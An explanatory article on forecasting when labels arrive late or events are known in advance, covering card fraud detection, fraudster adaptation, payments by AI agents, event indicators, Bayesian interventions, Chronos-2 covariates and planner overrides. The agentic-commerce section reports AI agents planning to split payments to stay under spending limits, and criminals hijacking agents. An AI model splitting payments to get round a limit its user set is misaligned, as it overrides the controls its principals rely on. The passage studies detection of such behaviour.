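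Most payments never reach an investigator. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) uses data from the payment company Worldline, covering about 200,000 transactions a day. About 0.2% of these, or roughly 400 a day, were fraudulent, but the investigators could check only 100 cards a day. Even with a perfect list, they could not have checked every fraud separately.

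The headphones are not on the list. The next chance to label the purchase as fraud comes in April, when the cardholder reads her statement and disputes the payment. Her bank returns the money to her through a chargeback, which *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) describes as one of the most common fraud labels in online commerce. The label arrives on 30 April, 60 days after the purchase.

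Estimates of the label delay differ. Tax and colleagues estimate that notifications of fraud from outside the company take days to weeks to arrive. Solozobov gives a range of 30 to 180 days, measured until a dispute or investigation is resolved. Some labels are also wrong. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their statements. If nobody disputes a stolen payment before the deadline, it will probably be recorded as legitimate.

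### Three thousand frauds before the first label

Suppose a gang starts a new scheme on 1 March and makes 50 payments a day. The payments get low scores, and every label takes exactly 60 days. By the time the first label arrives, the gang has made

60 × 50 = 3,000 fraudulent payments

At $180 each, that is $540,000. With a delay of 30 days the figure is 1,500 payments, and with 180 days it is 9,000.

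The first label doesn't stop the scheme, because one case isn't enough to show a pattern. If the gang makes 50 payments a day and the bank needs 200 labelled examples to train a model, collecting them takes four days. Regulated institutions must also check a model before they use it, as Solozobov (2026) points out in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. If the checks take two weeks, the gang has 18 days in total after the first label, enough for another 900 payments.

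Some victims notice sooner than others. If one in 50 reports the fraud within two days, the bank gets about one early report a day from the first week. But a bank with 400 frauds a day also gets many unrelated reports, and somebody has to notice that a few of the reports have something in common. Tax and colleagues describe how investigators who spot a new kind of attack write a rule to block similar payments until the model has learned the pattern.

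Until the labels arrive, the gang's payments can also make the model worse. Suppose the bank treats a payment as honest if nobody has disputed it after 30 days. On day 60, its training data will contain 1,500 of the gang's payments labelled honest, and a model trained on them will learn to approve more payments like them. The bank could wait longer before assigning labels, but then its training data would be older.

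The bank could also use labels that are still coming in, as the system in *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* does. If 20% of chargebacks normally arrive within two weeks, and the bank has received 12 for payments made two weeks ago, it can expect about 60 in the end. This estimate would be too low if the new victims noticed more slowly than earlier ones did, as they would with a scheme that takes small amounts under a familiar shop's name.

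The delay also affects the bank's performance figures. If the bank counts only labelled payments, a longer delay excludes more of the recent ones. Prati and de Faria (2026) warn in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that figures based only on labelled cases can be biased.

Label delay can also make the model less accurate, but some of the loss can be recovered. Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, tested 15 classifiers on twelve data streams, one of them a record of card payments. While each case waited for its label, labels from other cases updated the model, which then scored the waiting case again. Rescoring made up for the loss from delay on streams with concept drift, but had no effect where the patterns stayed the same. A second score would come too late for the bank to refuse the headphones payment, but it might come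 in time to stop the next payment on that card.

Awad and Sengar also tested oversampling, which adds artificial examples of the rare class to the training data. It gave a detectable benefit beyond rescoring in only one setting with real data. They warn that when labels are late, the artificial frauds are modelled on old ones and can reinforce an outdated pattern.

### Measuring performance when blocked payments have no label

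Blocking payments also makes it harder to measure a detector's recall, which is the share of frauds it catches. Suppose a detector blocks 80 of 100 frauds. Customers dispute the other 20, so only those get labels. If the bank counts only labelled payments, the detector's recall appears to be zero instead of 80%.

The bank can run a random audit, in which investigators establish the truth about 10% of blocked payments:

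| | Frauds | Frauds with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80 | 8 |
| Approved | 20 | 20 |

Recall among the labelled frauds is 8/28, or 29%, which is still far too low because each audited payment represents ten blocked ones. If the bank counts each of the eight audited frauds ten times, it gets the correct figure, 80/100.

Prati and de Faria tried this on 284,807 real card transactions, with simulated blocking and a simulated 10% audit. Without a correction, measured recall was about 42 percentage points too low. Weighting the audited payments as above reduced the average error to less than one point. A second method filled in the missing labels with the model's own estimated probabilities. Its recall estimate was one point too low when labels arrived immediately and 14 points too low when they arrived late.

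The detector in this test flagged roughly a quarter of all payments, far more than any bank could block, so the errors would not be the same size at a real bank. The weighting requires the exact probability that investigators audit each payment, but a bank that runs its own random audit will know this.

Another option is a control group, a random share of payments that the company approves whatever their score. Tax and colleagues say this gives an unbiased sample but means deliberately letting some fraud through. With Worldline's volumes, a 1% control group would contain 2,000 payments a day, about four of them fraudulent. At $180 per fraud, the group would cost at most $720 a day. The company could reduce this cost by approving risky payments mainly when the amount is small.

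Random checks are much less useful for finding a new scheme. The gang's 50 payments are one in 4,000 of the day's total. If investigators used all 100 daily checks on random payments, they would find one of the gang's about every 40 days and have no time for alerts. With five random checks a day, they would find one about every 800 days. Carcillo and colleagues tested using five checks on random payments and 95 on the highest-scoring ones. This detected fraud significantly less well than using all 100 on the highest-scoring payments.

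### Separate models for feedback and disputes

A bank gets its fraud labels from investigators and from customer disputes. Investigators' findings are only days old, but there are few of them and they cover only suspicious payments. Disputes can reveal fraud in any approved payment, but they arrive weeks or months later. If the bank put both kinds of label in one training set, the investigators' recent findings would be a tiny part of it.

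Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore proposed training two models. The feedback model learns from recent alerts that investigators have checked, and the delayed model learns from older payments whose labels have had time to arrive. Carcillo and colleagues use this design and combine the two scores as a weighted average:

risk = w × delayed score + (1 − w) × feedback score

Suppose w is 0.5, and the delayed model gives a payment a 4% chance of fraud because nothing like it appears in the old disputes. If investigators confirmed several similar frauds this week, the feedback model might give it 60%. The combined score is 32%, which could put the payment high on tomorrow's list.

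The feedback model can only learn from payments that produced an alert. The gang's payments get low scores, so investigators don't check them and the feedback model gets no examples. A single early report from a victim could provide the first example, if the bank treats it as feedback as soon as it arrives.

The investigators' findings also include few ordinary payments, so a model trained only on them learns a distorted picture of honest customers. To correct this, Carcillo and colleagues picked 1,000 unchecked payments at random each day and labelled them all as honest. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, about two of each day's labels would be wrong. Even so, the share of the top 100 alerts that were really fraud (the precision) improved by 5.84%.

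### Looking for fraud without labels

Anomaly detection looks for payments that differ from most others. It needs no examples of fraud, so it could catch a new scheme on its first day if the payments look unusual. Carcillo and colleagues tested six such methods and found their accuracy very low, well below that of models trained on investigators' labels. Tax and colleagues report that models trained on labels often do better in industry, especially at catching attacks already under way during training. Anomaly detection may still help with later attacks, but it can miss fraud that looks ordinary, such as the purchase of a $180 pair of headphones, and many unusual purchases are honest.

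Proxy monitoring checks a fraud detector's inputs and scores for signs that the detector no longer works. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without labels on about 590,000 card transactions. The combined monitors detected every simulated change that affected the inputs. They missed the change that altered only which payments were fraudulent, which no test of inputs alone can detect. A thief can therefore avoid triggering the monitors by making purchases that resemble those of ordinary customers.

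Companies can also monitor signals from their own operations, such as the share of payments they refuse or the number waiting for review. Solozobov describes how the payment company Adyen runs additional models in the background and compares their decisions with the live model's. If the decisions start to differ, something has probably changed. But models trained on the same old labels may all make the same mistake.

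### An opponent who studies the detector

Thieves make money from a fraud detector's mistakes, so they have a reason to search for them. In contrast, a weather forecast doesn't change the weather, and drivers who respond to a traffic forecast gain nothing from making it wrong.

Suppose thieves know 20 ways to use a stolen card, and a detector blocks 19 of them. If they chose among the methods at random, the detector would stop 95% of their payments. But a thief can try each method once with a small payment, then use only the one that works. The detector blocks 19 of the small payments and none of the later ones, so its recall drops from 95% to almost zero even though the detector hasn't changed.

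A good result on past data is weaker evidence of future performance for a fraud detector than for a weather model. A test on last year's data measures performance on attacks that thieves chose before the detector existed, and they can choose new ones once it is in use.

Tax and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which a fraudster whose attempt fails is likely to modify it until it succeeds. Fraudsters then tend to use the successful method more and more, and the blocked ones less. Sometimes they retry an old method to check whether the detector still catches it. A bank that deletes examples of an old fraud method from its training data because nobody has used the method for a year could make it work again.

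Thieves can influence the model's inputs only through what they buy, when and from whom. They can easily choose a smaller amount, but they would struggle to give a stolen card a five-year history with a particular shop. Inputs that are hard to fake should therefore stay useful for longer. Tax and colleagues caution, however, that researchers have little insight into how fraudsters adapt in practice.

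### What can be foreseen?

Nobody outside a fraud gang knows what it will do next, but an analyst can work out where the profits would be. Tax and colleagues suggest borrowing attack trees from computer security. The analyst starts with the thief's goal, such as turning a stolen card number into cash, and lists the ways to reach it. A thief could buy headphones and resell them, buy gift cards, or book a refundable hotel room and try to redirect the refund. The analyst then checks which existing control, if any, would stop each one. The field has no established method for finding attacks that a platform would allow but nobody has yet tried, so Tax and colleagues present this as an open problem.

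A company sets the launch date of a new payment product in advance. On the first day, the product has no confirmed frauds to learn from, so a model trained on older products may score its payments badly. The company can start with low spending limits and have investigators check an unusually large share of payments. This reduces losses and produces labels within days.

Rule changes can also help a bank predict what thieves will do. If a bank announces that payments above $50 will need a code from the customer's phone, it should expect thieves to make payments of $49. When banks introduced chip cards, counterfeit cards became harder to use in shops, but the chips didn't protect card numbers typed into websites. Banks could expect thieves to turn to online purchases, and many thieves did.

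This kind of reasoning can identify a likely target and sometimes the earliest date of an attack, but it can't provide the number of attacks or the examples a model needs for training. The bank can still act on it, for instance by limiting how many $49 payments a card can make in an hour.

### When honest customers change their habits

A detector also needs time to learn that honest customers' behaviour has changed. Suppose a bank handles 200,000 payments a day and flags 0.1% of the honest ones, or about 200 false alarms a day. In the week before Christmas, volume doubles. The share of honest payments flagged also rises to 0.3%, because people buy presents from shops they have never used and send them to other people's addresses. False alarms increase sixfold, to about 1,200 a day. Either investigators take longer to reach the real frauds, or the bank raises its threshold for flagging payments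 and misses more of them.

The bank can prepare for Christmas because it knows the date and has records from earlier years, but label delay makes this harder. With a 60-day delay, the latest reliable labels in mid-December come from mid-October, before the shopping season. The bank has to use last year's labelled examples of Christmas shopping, and thieves may have changed their methods since then.

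*New Behaviors Derail Old Training*, a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting on the pandemic, describes a surge in purchases of power tools and gardening supplies in spring 2020, along with higher demand for soap in shops. Neither a calendar nor the previous year's data would have helped anticipate these changes. Surges in tool and gardening purchases used to trigger alerts at Featurespace, which supplies fraud detection to banks and insurers, so the company revised its models to treat them as normal. The summary doesn't give the number of honest customers affected. The revision may also have helped some thieves, since power tools are easy to resell.

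A company can cause the same problem itself. When an online shop redesigns its payment page, honest customers start to behave differently from the customers in the training data. Tax and colleagues expect anomaly detectors to produce a spike of false alarms with every such release. The shop's developers know the release date, so they can warn the fraud team. Companies often test a change on a fraction of users first, which gives the team a sample of the new honest behaviour before the full release.

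### Purchases by AI agents

AI agents can now choose a service and pay for it without asking their user to confirm each payment. A detector trained on human shoppers has no examples of this behaviour in its training data. Dozens of payments to unfamiliar sellers at three in the morning would look like theft if a person made them, but they may be normal for an agent. Checking identity doesn't establish whether the payments are fraudulent, because the agent is using payment details that its user gave it.

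*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, September 2026) tests fraud detection for such payments across twenty classes of fraud. In six of them, the seller is who it claims to be but takes too much, for example by charging more than it quoted or adding an invented fee. Srivastava and Paul both work for Gordon AI, a company in this market, and they wrote both the attacks and the detectors they tested.

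Four of the classes can leave traces in an agent's written reasoning, such as a plan to split a payment to stay under a spending limit. Srivastava and Paul ran the jailbreak detectors of garak, a widely used security scanner, on this text. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a language model ignore its rules. The scanner detected a jailbreak they included as a control, but it scored zero on all four classes because behaviour such as splitting a payment is not a jailbreak. A company that relied on it to prevent payment fraud would have had no protection against these classes.

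Srivastava and Paul's own detectors also performed poorly. They flagged 6.5% of honest sessions and did no better than chance on eight of the twenty classes. They caught only 3% of cases in which a seller charged more than the quoted price. The fraudulent sellers added 15% to 70%, but about one honest purchase in seven also cost over 15% more than its quote. A stricter limit would have caught more of the fraud but would also have refused about a fifth of honest purchases.

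The company has an interest in the market, which is a reason for caution about the scanner result, but less so about the failures of its own tools. Srivastava and Paul based the synthetic sessions on 1,068 real settlements, more than 80% of them made by one customer's agent. Most classes have only about 30 test cases, so their individual detection rates are rough.

The payments are also tiny. The median was $0.007, and Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. Running the detectors on the test traffic and reviewing the alerts cost $138, to protect payments worth $18. Even at ten cents a review, the cost would exceed the value of the payments. Detection breaks even at a median payment of about five cents, and above 50 cents the costs resemble those of ordinary fraud detection.

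For the smallest payments, it is practical for a person to examine an agent once enough evidence has built up, but not to review every payment. This removes the fastest source of labels. The benchmark's payment system also lacks the slower source, chargebacks, because it has no way to reverse or dispute a payment. A new scheme there could run for much longer than 60 days before anyone confirmed it.

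*Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) also simulates larger agent payments, testing a system that checks an agent's identity, spending limit and permitted purchases. The system caught every simulated purchase outside the agent's permissions, but only 72% of cases in which a criminal had taken over a legitimate agent. Software can check a written limit from the first day because it needs no history to do so. But a hijacked agent has the right identity and can stay within its limits, so the system has to recognise unusual behaviour, and there is little record yet of what is usual. Ogunsusi, who works in fraud risk at American Express, says the system still needs testing on real agent payments.

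Srivastava and Paul argue from incentives that where buyers can reverse a payment through a chargeback, the easiest fraud may be to let an agent buy something and then claim that it acted without permission. They expect this to become the main kind of fraud in those settings, because nothing currently records what the buyer allowed the agent to do. They have no data on such claims, but a bank could start recording each agent's permissions before the first disputes arrive. Without such a record, the bank could not tell a false claim from a true one, and an honest seller's payment could end up labelled as fraud in the training data.

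## How can a known future event be put into a forecast?

A fixture list or a signed lease can improve a forecast only if somebody turns it into numbers the model can use. The date is usually easy to find, because it comes from the calendar or the announcement. The size of the effect has to come from earlier events, similar events elsewhere or a person's judgement.

### Event indicators

An event indicator is a variable that equals 1 when an event takes place and 0 otherwise. On the road near the football stadium, each home match doubles a Saturday journey of 10 minutes. A regression with an indicator for home matches gives

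travel time = 10 + 10 × home match

The plain average of the past 17 Saturdays was 13.5 minutes, which was wrong every week. With the indicator, the forecaster looks up next Saturday in the fixture list, enters 1 or 0, and gets a forecast of 20 or 10 minutes.

When a regression has only one indicator, the estimated effect is the average on event days minus the average on other days. Suppose journeys on otherwise similar Saturdays vary with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The standard error of the estimated effect is then

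3 × √(1/match days + 1/other days)

With six matches in 17 Saturdays, this is about 1.5 minutes. With one match, it is 3.1 minutes, and with none, the formula divides by zero.

The forecaster also has to decide whether an effect adds a fixed amount to normal sales or multiplies them. If a promotion raised sales from 200 bottles to 320 at a large shop, an additive model predicts 170 bottles at a small shop that normally sells 50. A multiplicative model predicts 80, which is more plausible. Forecasters usually fit the multiplicative model by running the regression on the logarithm of sales.

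A single indicator assigns the same effect to every event, but using separate indicators for different kinds of event leaves fewer examples of each kind. In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) used one indicator for both Sundays and public holidays to forecast electricity demand in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, because demand falls on both and there are too few holidays to estimate their effect separately.

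The models still forecast poorly on some days close to holidays, including 4 October 2024 and 20 June 2025, both Fridays after a Thursday public holiday. Many people take such Fridays off, but the indicator was 0, as on any working day. Hertel and colleagues suggest adding inputs for long weekends and school holidays.

### Changing a model's estimate in advance

Indicators suit events that recur. The 300 office workers above the café will leave only once, and their departure will change sales permanently. In a Bayesian dynamic model, the café's owner can account for this with an intervention, which is a change to the model's estimates made before the change in sales appears in the data.

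The statistician Mike West developed this approach with Jeff Harrison at the University of Warwick in the 1980s, partly through work on demand forecasting for companies such as ICI. In *A Conversation with Mike West* (Lopes and Ascolani, 2025), West said that one attraction of these models was that they could use many forms of information, including subjective judgement. *Subjective intervention in formal models* (1989), which West wrote with Harrison, treats the model and its users as parts of one forecasting system. It calls the changes that users make in advance "feedforward interventions", a term from control engineering.

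The simplest dynamic model has one moving quantity, the level of sales. It stores an estimate of the level and a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. After each day, it updates the estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (sales − old estimate)

K = level variance / (level variance + noise variance)

Suppose the café's estimate is 100 sandwiches a day, with a level variance of 25 and a noise variance of 100. K is then 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards each day's sales. If the office staff leave and sales settle at 70, the estimate falls to 94 after one day and 80 after five. A café that made the forecast quantity each day would have about 100 sandwiches left over in the first five days.

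Now suppose the owner expects to lose 40 sales a day, give or take 15. She lowers the estimate to 60 and adds 15², or 225, to the level variance, which raises it to 250. K rises to 0.71, so the model now learns quickly from the first day's sales. If she knows the date but has no idea of the effect, she can leave the estimate at 100 and add only the extra variance. These are the forecasts if the café sells 70 sandwiches on the first day:

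| Information entered | Forecast for day 1 | Forecast for day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94 |
| Date only | 100 | 79 |
| Date and estimated drop | 60 | 67 |

Her estimate of the drop was 10 too large, but it still produced the best forecasts on both days. The date alone didn't improve the first forecast but removed most of the error from the second.

Software can also widen the variance automatically. *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models* (West and Harrison, 1986) describes a method that detects abrupt changes from poor forecasts and then adapts the model. Unlike intervention, this method reacts to data, so it cannot start until sales have fallen.

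A forecaster doesn't want a one-day event, such as a street party, to change the model's estimate of normal sales. Atkinson (1997) describes a simple intervention that adds one parameter for the affected observation, much like the variable for the panic weeks of 2020. Adding the parameter has the same effect on the other estimates as deleting the day from the record.

Interventions are still useful where companies have plenty of data. Yanchenko, Tierney and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Discussions of Multivariate Dynamic Modeling for Bayesian Forecasting of Business*, forecast retail revenue 12 weeks ahead. With enough history, they would model holidays as part of the seasonal pattern. With less, they think the forecaster should bring in outside information about holiday effects.

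### Entering a total

Sometimes a person estimates a total but the model forecasts its parts. A bakery's software forecasts sales of 100 white loaves and 100 rye, with standard deviations of 10 and 20 and independent errors. The organiser of the festival next door thinks the bakery will sell 250 loaves altogether. The usual method shares out the extra 50 in proportion to the variances, 100 and 400, which gives 110 white loaves and 140 rye.

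West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, objects to the reasoning behind this method. The method treats the total of 250 as if it had already been observed, so the new forecast contains no uncertainty about the total. But the figure came from outside the model, and West argues that using it is more naturally seen as a decision than as statistical inference.

An alternative, entropic tilting, uses the distribution closest to the original forecast among those with an expected total of 250. If the original forecasts are bell-shaped, this again gives 110 and 140, but the total keeps its standard deviation of 22 loaves, so the baker can plan for the chance that the organiser is wrong. Neither method uses information about what festival visitors eat. Rye gets most of the extra loaves only because its sales varied more in the past.

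Outside information may cover a different period from the forecast. For example, a sales team may estimate sales for a quarter while the model forecasts each month. *Time series forecasts and extra-model information* (1989) extends methods for combining outside information with model forecasts to models with several related series.

### Known future covariates in Chronos-2

A known future covariate is an input whose future values are available when the forecast is made, such as a holiday, a planned promotion or the time a patient is due to take a pill. Mamun, Cook and Ghasemzadeh (2025), in *AIMI*, forecast whether heart patients would take their pills in the next hour, and found that adding the prescribed time to phone-sensor data improved the forecasts. They trained and tested their models on only 22 people and balanced the test data with artificial examples, so the reported 93% accuracy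 may not hold in daily use.

A regression must be fitted separately for each shop. Amazon's time-series foundation model Chronos-2 takes a shop's past sales and covariates as input and estimates the relation between them while it makes the forecast, without changing its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The input is a table with one row for each series, such as sales, promotions and holidays. Past columns contain all the recorded values. Future columns contain the planned promotions and holidays but leave sales blank, and a second table marks the missing entries. The model divides each row into short stretches of time and converts each stretch into a vector, or list of numbers.

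It then updates these vectors using attention, which mixes in information from other vectors and gives more weight to the most relevant ones. Ansari and colleagues alternate two kinds of attention. Time attention mixes vectors from the same row at different times, while group attention mixes vectors from different rows at the same time.

Suppose a promotion is planned for a future week, and sales were 60% above normal in six past weeks that had one. Roughly, group attention adds the promotion to the description of each week's sales, including the future week, whose sales are still blank. Time attention can then match that week with the six earlier ones and base the forecast on their high sales. The actual calculation is more complicated, because one stretch can cover several weeks and the model repeats both steps many times.

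Ansari and colleagues found few real datasets with useful covariates, so they trained their model to handle them with synthetic data alone. They generated random series and made some influence others, either at once or after a delay. In some training tasks, they gave the model the future values of a few series and trained it to forecast the rest.

The model outputs 21 quantiles. The 90% quantile, for example, is a level that sales should stay below nine times out of ten. A shop can order up to a high quantile if running out is expensive, or up to a lower one if leftovers are expensive.

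### How much do covariates help?

In one example, Chronos-2 forecast weekly sales at the Rossmann drugstore chain over the next quarter. From sales history alone, it produced a nearly flat forecast with a wide range. When it also received data on promotions, holidays, store openings and past customer numbers, its forecast followed the rises and falls in actual sales. Ansari and colleagues chose this example because it was the retail task with the largest gain, so most shops would probably gain less.

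In a later paper extending their first report, Ansari and colleagues use a skill score, the average percentage by which a model reduces the error of a simple forecast that repeats last season's value. Sharing information between series raised Chronos-2's skill score by 4.1 percentage points over all 100 tasks in the benchmark, including the 42 with covariates, where Chronos-2 gained most. It also scored 11.8 points above CatBoost, the best of the methods trained separately for each task, and 5.2 points above the strongest rival foundation model in the comparison.

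Hertel and colleagues provide an independent test on grid data that the team at Amazon did not choose. They made 24-hour forecasts over one year, with and without three covariates: temperature, sunshine and the indicator for Sundays and holidays. These are the average errors in megawatts, for a region with a typical peak of about 14,000:

| Model | Without covariates | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
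| Chronos-2 | 214.0 | 156.2 |
| TabPFN-TS, a rival foundation model | 238.1 | 163.2 |

The covariates reduced the errors by 27.0% and 31.5%. A model trained on nearly nine years of data from the same grid did slightly better, with an error of 150.2 megawatts, but the same design trained on only one year of data had an error of 213.4 megawatts. Foundation models are therefore most useful when local data are scarce.

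The holiday indicator had little influence on most days but a large influence around holidays. It lowered Chronos-2's forecast on 1 May 2025 and raised it again on 2 May. Without the indicator, the low demand on 1 May could have looked like the start of a lasting fall.

These percentages are an upper limit for daily operation, because Hertel and colleagues used the actual weather instead of a weather forecast. The date of a holiday is known a year ahead, but tomorrow's temperature has to be predicted, and any error in that prediction carries over into the demand forecast.

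Ansari and colleagues also tested Chronos-2 on a shop that closed for an extended period. When the model had only the sales history, the run of zeros made its forecast much more uncertain. Adding a covariate for whether the shop was open identified the zeros as the result of a temporary closure. The model then forecast low sales with little uncertainty during the closure and a recovery on the reopening date.

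### An event with no earlier example

A regression cannot estimate the effect of an indicator that has been 0 throughout the record, as a lockdown indicator would have been before 2020. A foundation model such as Chronos-2 has the same difficulty. If a new column contains only zeros in the past and a 1 next Tuesday, the 1 could stand for a street festival that triples sales or for roadworks that halve them. Chronos-2 would receive the same numbers in both cases, so it would produce the same forecast. Its training on other series might suggest how large unusual changes tend to be, but not whether this one will be a rise or a fall.

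A description such as "street festival" would distinguish the two cases, but Chronos-2 accepts only numbers and categories, so using text requires a language model.

A familiar event can also occur in an unfamiliar pattern. Ansari and colleagues gave Chronos-2 a shop's history with occasional promotions, then a future schedule with a promotion every week. The model forecast high sales throughout, but with a much wider range than usual, which is appropriate because the history contained no such schedule. The central forecast could still be too high, because constant promotions may work less well than occasional ones, as with the shampoo discount every Friday.

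### Borrowing from similar events

A forecaster with no example of an event at one shop can use examples from other shops. Suppose a shop has never run a promotion, but five comparable shops have run many. Their average sales increases (uplifts) were 40%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 75%. The mean is 60%, so this is the forecast uplift for the shop's first promotion. If the shop normally sells 200 bottles of shampoo a week, the forecast is 320 a week during the promotion.

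The five figures also show how much shops differ. Their deviations from the mean are −20, −5, 0, 10 and 15 percentage points, and the variance is

(400 + 25 + 0 + 100 + 225) / 4 = 187.5

The results of individual promotions also vary because of weather, competitors and chance. If this noise has a variance of 400, or a standard deviation of 20 points, the result of the first promotion has a total variance of 587.5 and a 95% range from about 12% to 108%. The shop should therefore be careful about ordering exactly 320 bottles.

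The first promotion raises sales by only 20%. This is within the range, so it could be a sign that promotions work less well at this shop, or it could be bad luck. The Bayesian estimate is a compromise between the two explanations:

weight on own result = 187.5 / (187.5 + 400) ≈ 0.32

next estimate = 60 + 0.32 × (20 − 60) ≈ 47%

The shop would plan for about 294 bottles next time. It would plan for 240 if it used only its own result, and 320 if it used only the other shops' results. As the shop runs more promotions, the average of its own results becomes less noisy and gets more weight. After ten promotions with an average uplift of 20%, the weight would be 0.82 and the estimated uplift would be 27%.

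The calculation depends on a variance estimated from only five shops. If the true variance between shops were four times as large, the estimate after one promotion would be 34% instead of 47%. The calculation also depends on which shops were chosen. If head office remembers only the promotions that went well, the initial estimate of 60% is too high.

Yanchenko and colleagues make the same point about new products, which have no sales history. A model that shares information within a hierarchy, such as across products in one category, can still forecast their sales. Chronos-2 can also share information between shops if a forecaster puts their sales in one group. Ansari and colleagues found that this helped most on a benchmark where many series were short, but they did not separately test the first occurrence of an event.

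People can also supply the comparisons. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to list similar past cases, rate how similar each was and say how each had turned out. An administrator then used a fixed rule to turn these answers into forecasts of the decisions made in eight real conflicts. Experts who did not use this procedure were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy was 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

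The 60% may partly reflect better-informed experts, and a conflict is quite different from a shampoo promotion. But *Providing Support for the Use of Analogies in Demand Forecasting Tasks* (Lee, Goodwin and colleagues, 2007) tested a similar idea on promotions and found that software could improve people's forecasts by helping them find similar past promotions and adjust for the differences.

### When planners change the forecast

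Many companies rely on a less formal method called an override. Software produces a forecast, and a planner who has heard about a promotion or a lost customer changes the number.

The best-known evidence comes from *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009). It compares the errors of the software's forecasts with those of the planners' final versions, using more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of the companies, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average.

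Large overrides tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. This is probably because planners make large changes when they have important news, such as a major order, but make many small ones in response to random movements or to feel in control. Even a correct small change helps little, since adding five bottles to a forecast can reduce the error by at most five.

Upward overrides were also much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones. They were more often in the wrong direction, with demand turning out below the software's forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues attribute this to optimism. Sales staff hope that a promotion will work, and a forecast can easily turn into a target. A planner who lowers a forecast has probably had to justify the change with reliable information.

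An override in the right direction can still make a forecast worse if it is too large. If the software forecasts 200 bottles and the shop sells 260, any override between 200 and 320 reduces the error. Raising the forecast to 300 reduces the error from 60 bottles to 40, but raising it to 350 increases the error to 90.

One remedy is to average the two forecasts. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) found that an equal mix of model and manager forecast catalogue sales and coupon use more accurately than either alone. In the example, averaging 350 and 200 gives 275, which is only 15 bottles too high. But averaging would also weaken a well-founded downward override. If a customer who buys half the stock has gone bankrupt, the forecast should fall by half, and averaging would lower it by only a quarter.

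### Do overrides merely add bias?

A sceptic can argue that overrides mostly add optimism to a sound forecast, and that their gains come from information the company should have given to the software. Research on promotions partly supports this view. In *Analysis of Judgmental Adjustments in the Presence of Promotions*, Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues (2013) studied weekly data from a manufacturer. Planners' overrides sometimes improved the basic forecasts during promotions, but a statistical model with data on past promotions had lower errors overall.

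Extra information can also make planners less accurate. In two experiments, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal (2019) gave forecasters a basic forecast, the average uplift from past promotions and other details of the kind that circulate in companies. *Use and Misuse of Information in Supply Chain Forecasting of Promotion Effects* reports that these details distracted people from the average, which was the most useful figure they had. In the shop with the 60% average, a confident email from the marketing department could distract the planner from that figure.

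Planners have remained optimistic even with better software. *Evaluating Human Behaviour in Response to AI Recommendations for Judgemental Forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examines how planners at a large retailer adjusted forecasts from an AI system. Large upward changes were common but often inaccurate, while large downward changes were rarer and generally more accurate.

But the evidence doesn't support banning overrides. They improved accuracy in three of the four supply-chain companies, and Trapero and colleagues found that planners' judgement still helped when combined with the promotion model. The case for an override is strongest when the planner has specific news that the model lacks and the expected effect is large. If the promotion is already in the model, an override can count it twice. For example, a forecast of 320 bottles may already include the 60% uplift,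 and a planner who adds another 60% will order 512.

For a regular promotion with a good record, a covariate is usually better than an override, because the model can estimate the effect from every past example. An override is better for the café owner who hears about the office move, because the event has no precedent in her sales data, the expected drop is large, and she has no reason to exaggerate it. Even if her estimate is wrong by a third, the café will waste less food than if she leaves the forecast alone.

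## Can language models supply knowledge of coming events?

Unlike Chronos-2, a language model can read the words "street festival", and its training text includes accounts of many other festivals. Several research groups therefore propose using a language model to read announcements and news, infer how they will affect a series, and adjust the numerical forecast.

Suppose a web page carries the words "Mill Street Food Festival, Saturday 13 June, from noon". To help the bakery next door, a model has to do four things:

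- Find the page among many others about different streets and festivals.
- Date the event. The page gives no year, and 13 June was a Saturday in both 2020 and 2026.
- Judge the direction of the effect. Visitors may buy bread, or the food stalls may take the bakery's customers.
- Estimate the size of the effect, which could be 20 loaves or 200.

If a model gets each of four steps right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right only about 66% of the time. Most benchmarks supply the answer to at least one step, so a model can score well without being tested on that step.

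### When the text already gives the effect

Williams and colleagues first released the benchmark *Context is Key* in 2024. Its 71 tasks draw on 2,644 time series from seven fields, including electricity, road traffic and fire-brigade callouts. Each task includes the relevant text, so the model does not have to search for it. The models tested in the paper are now old, but later benchmarks build on its design.

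In tasks like the one about the cash machine, the researchers chose the effect themselves. Another task includes a warning that coming weather will cause a surge in electricity demand, and the researchers added such a surge to the data. A model does well if it applies the surge as described, but the test does not show whether real weather would have raised demand by that amount.

The scoring gives extra weight to the period that the text is about:

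score = α × (½ × average error inside the period + ½ × average error outside it + 10 × penalty)

The factor α puts tasks with different units on one scale. The penalty applies to forecasts that break a limit given in the text, such as a maximum value. The error is the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole range of predicted outcomes with what happened. For a forecast of a single number, it equals the absolute error.

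Suppose customers can't reach a cash machine for three days of a 30-day forecast. A model that doesn't use the notice predicts 100 withdrawals on each of those days but is exactly right on the other 27. Its plain average error is 10, and its weighted error is 50 before scaling. The plain average makes the model look fairly good even though it missed the only event in the month.

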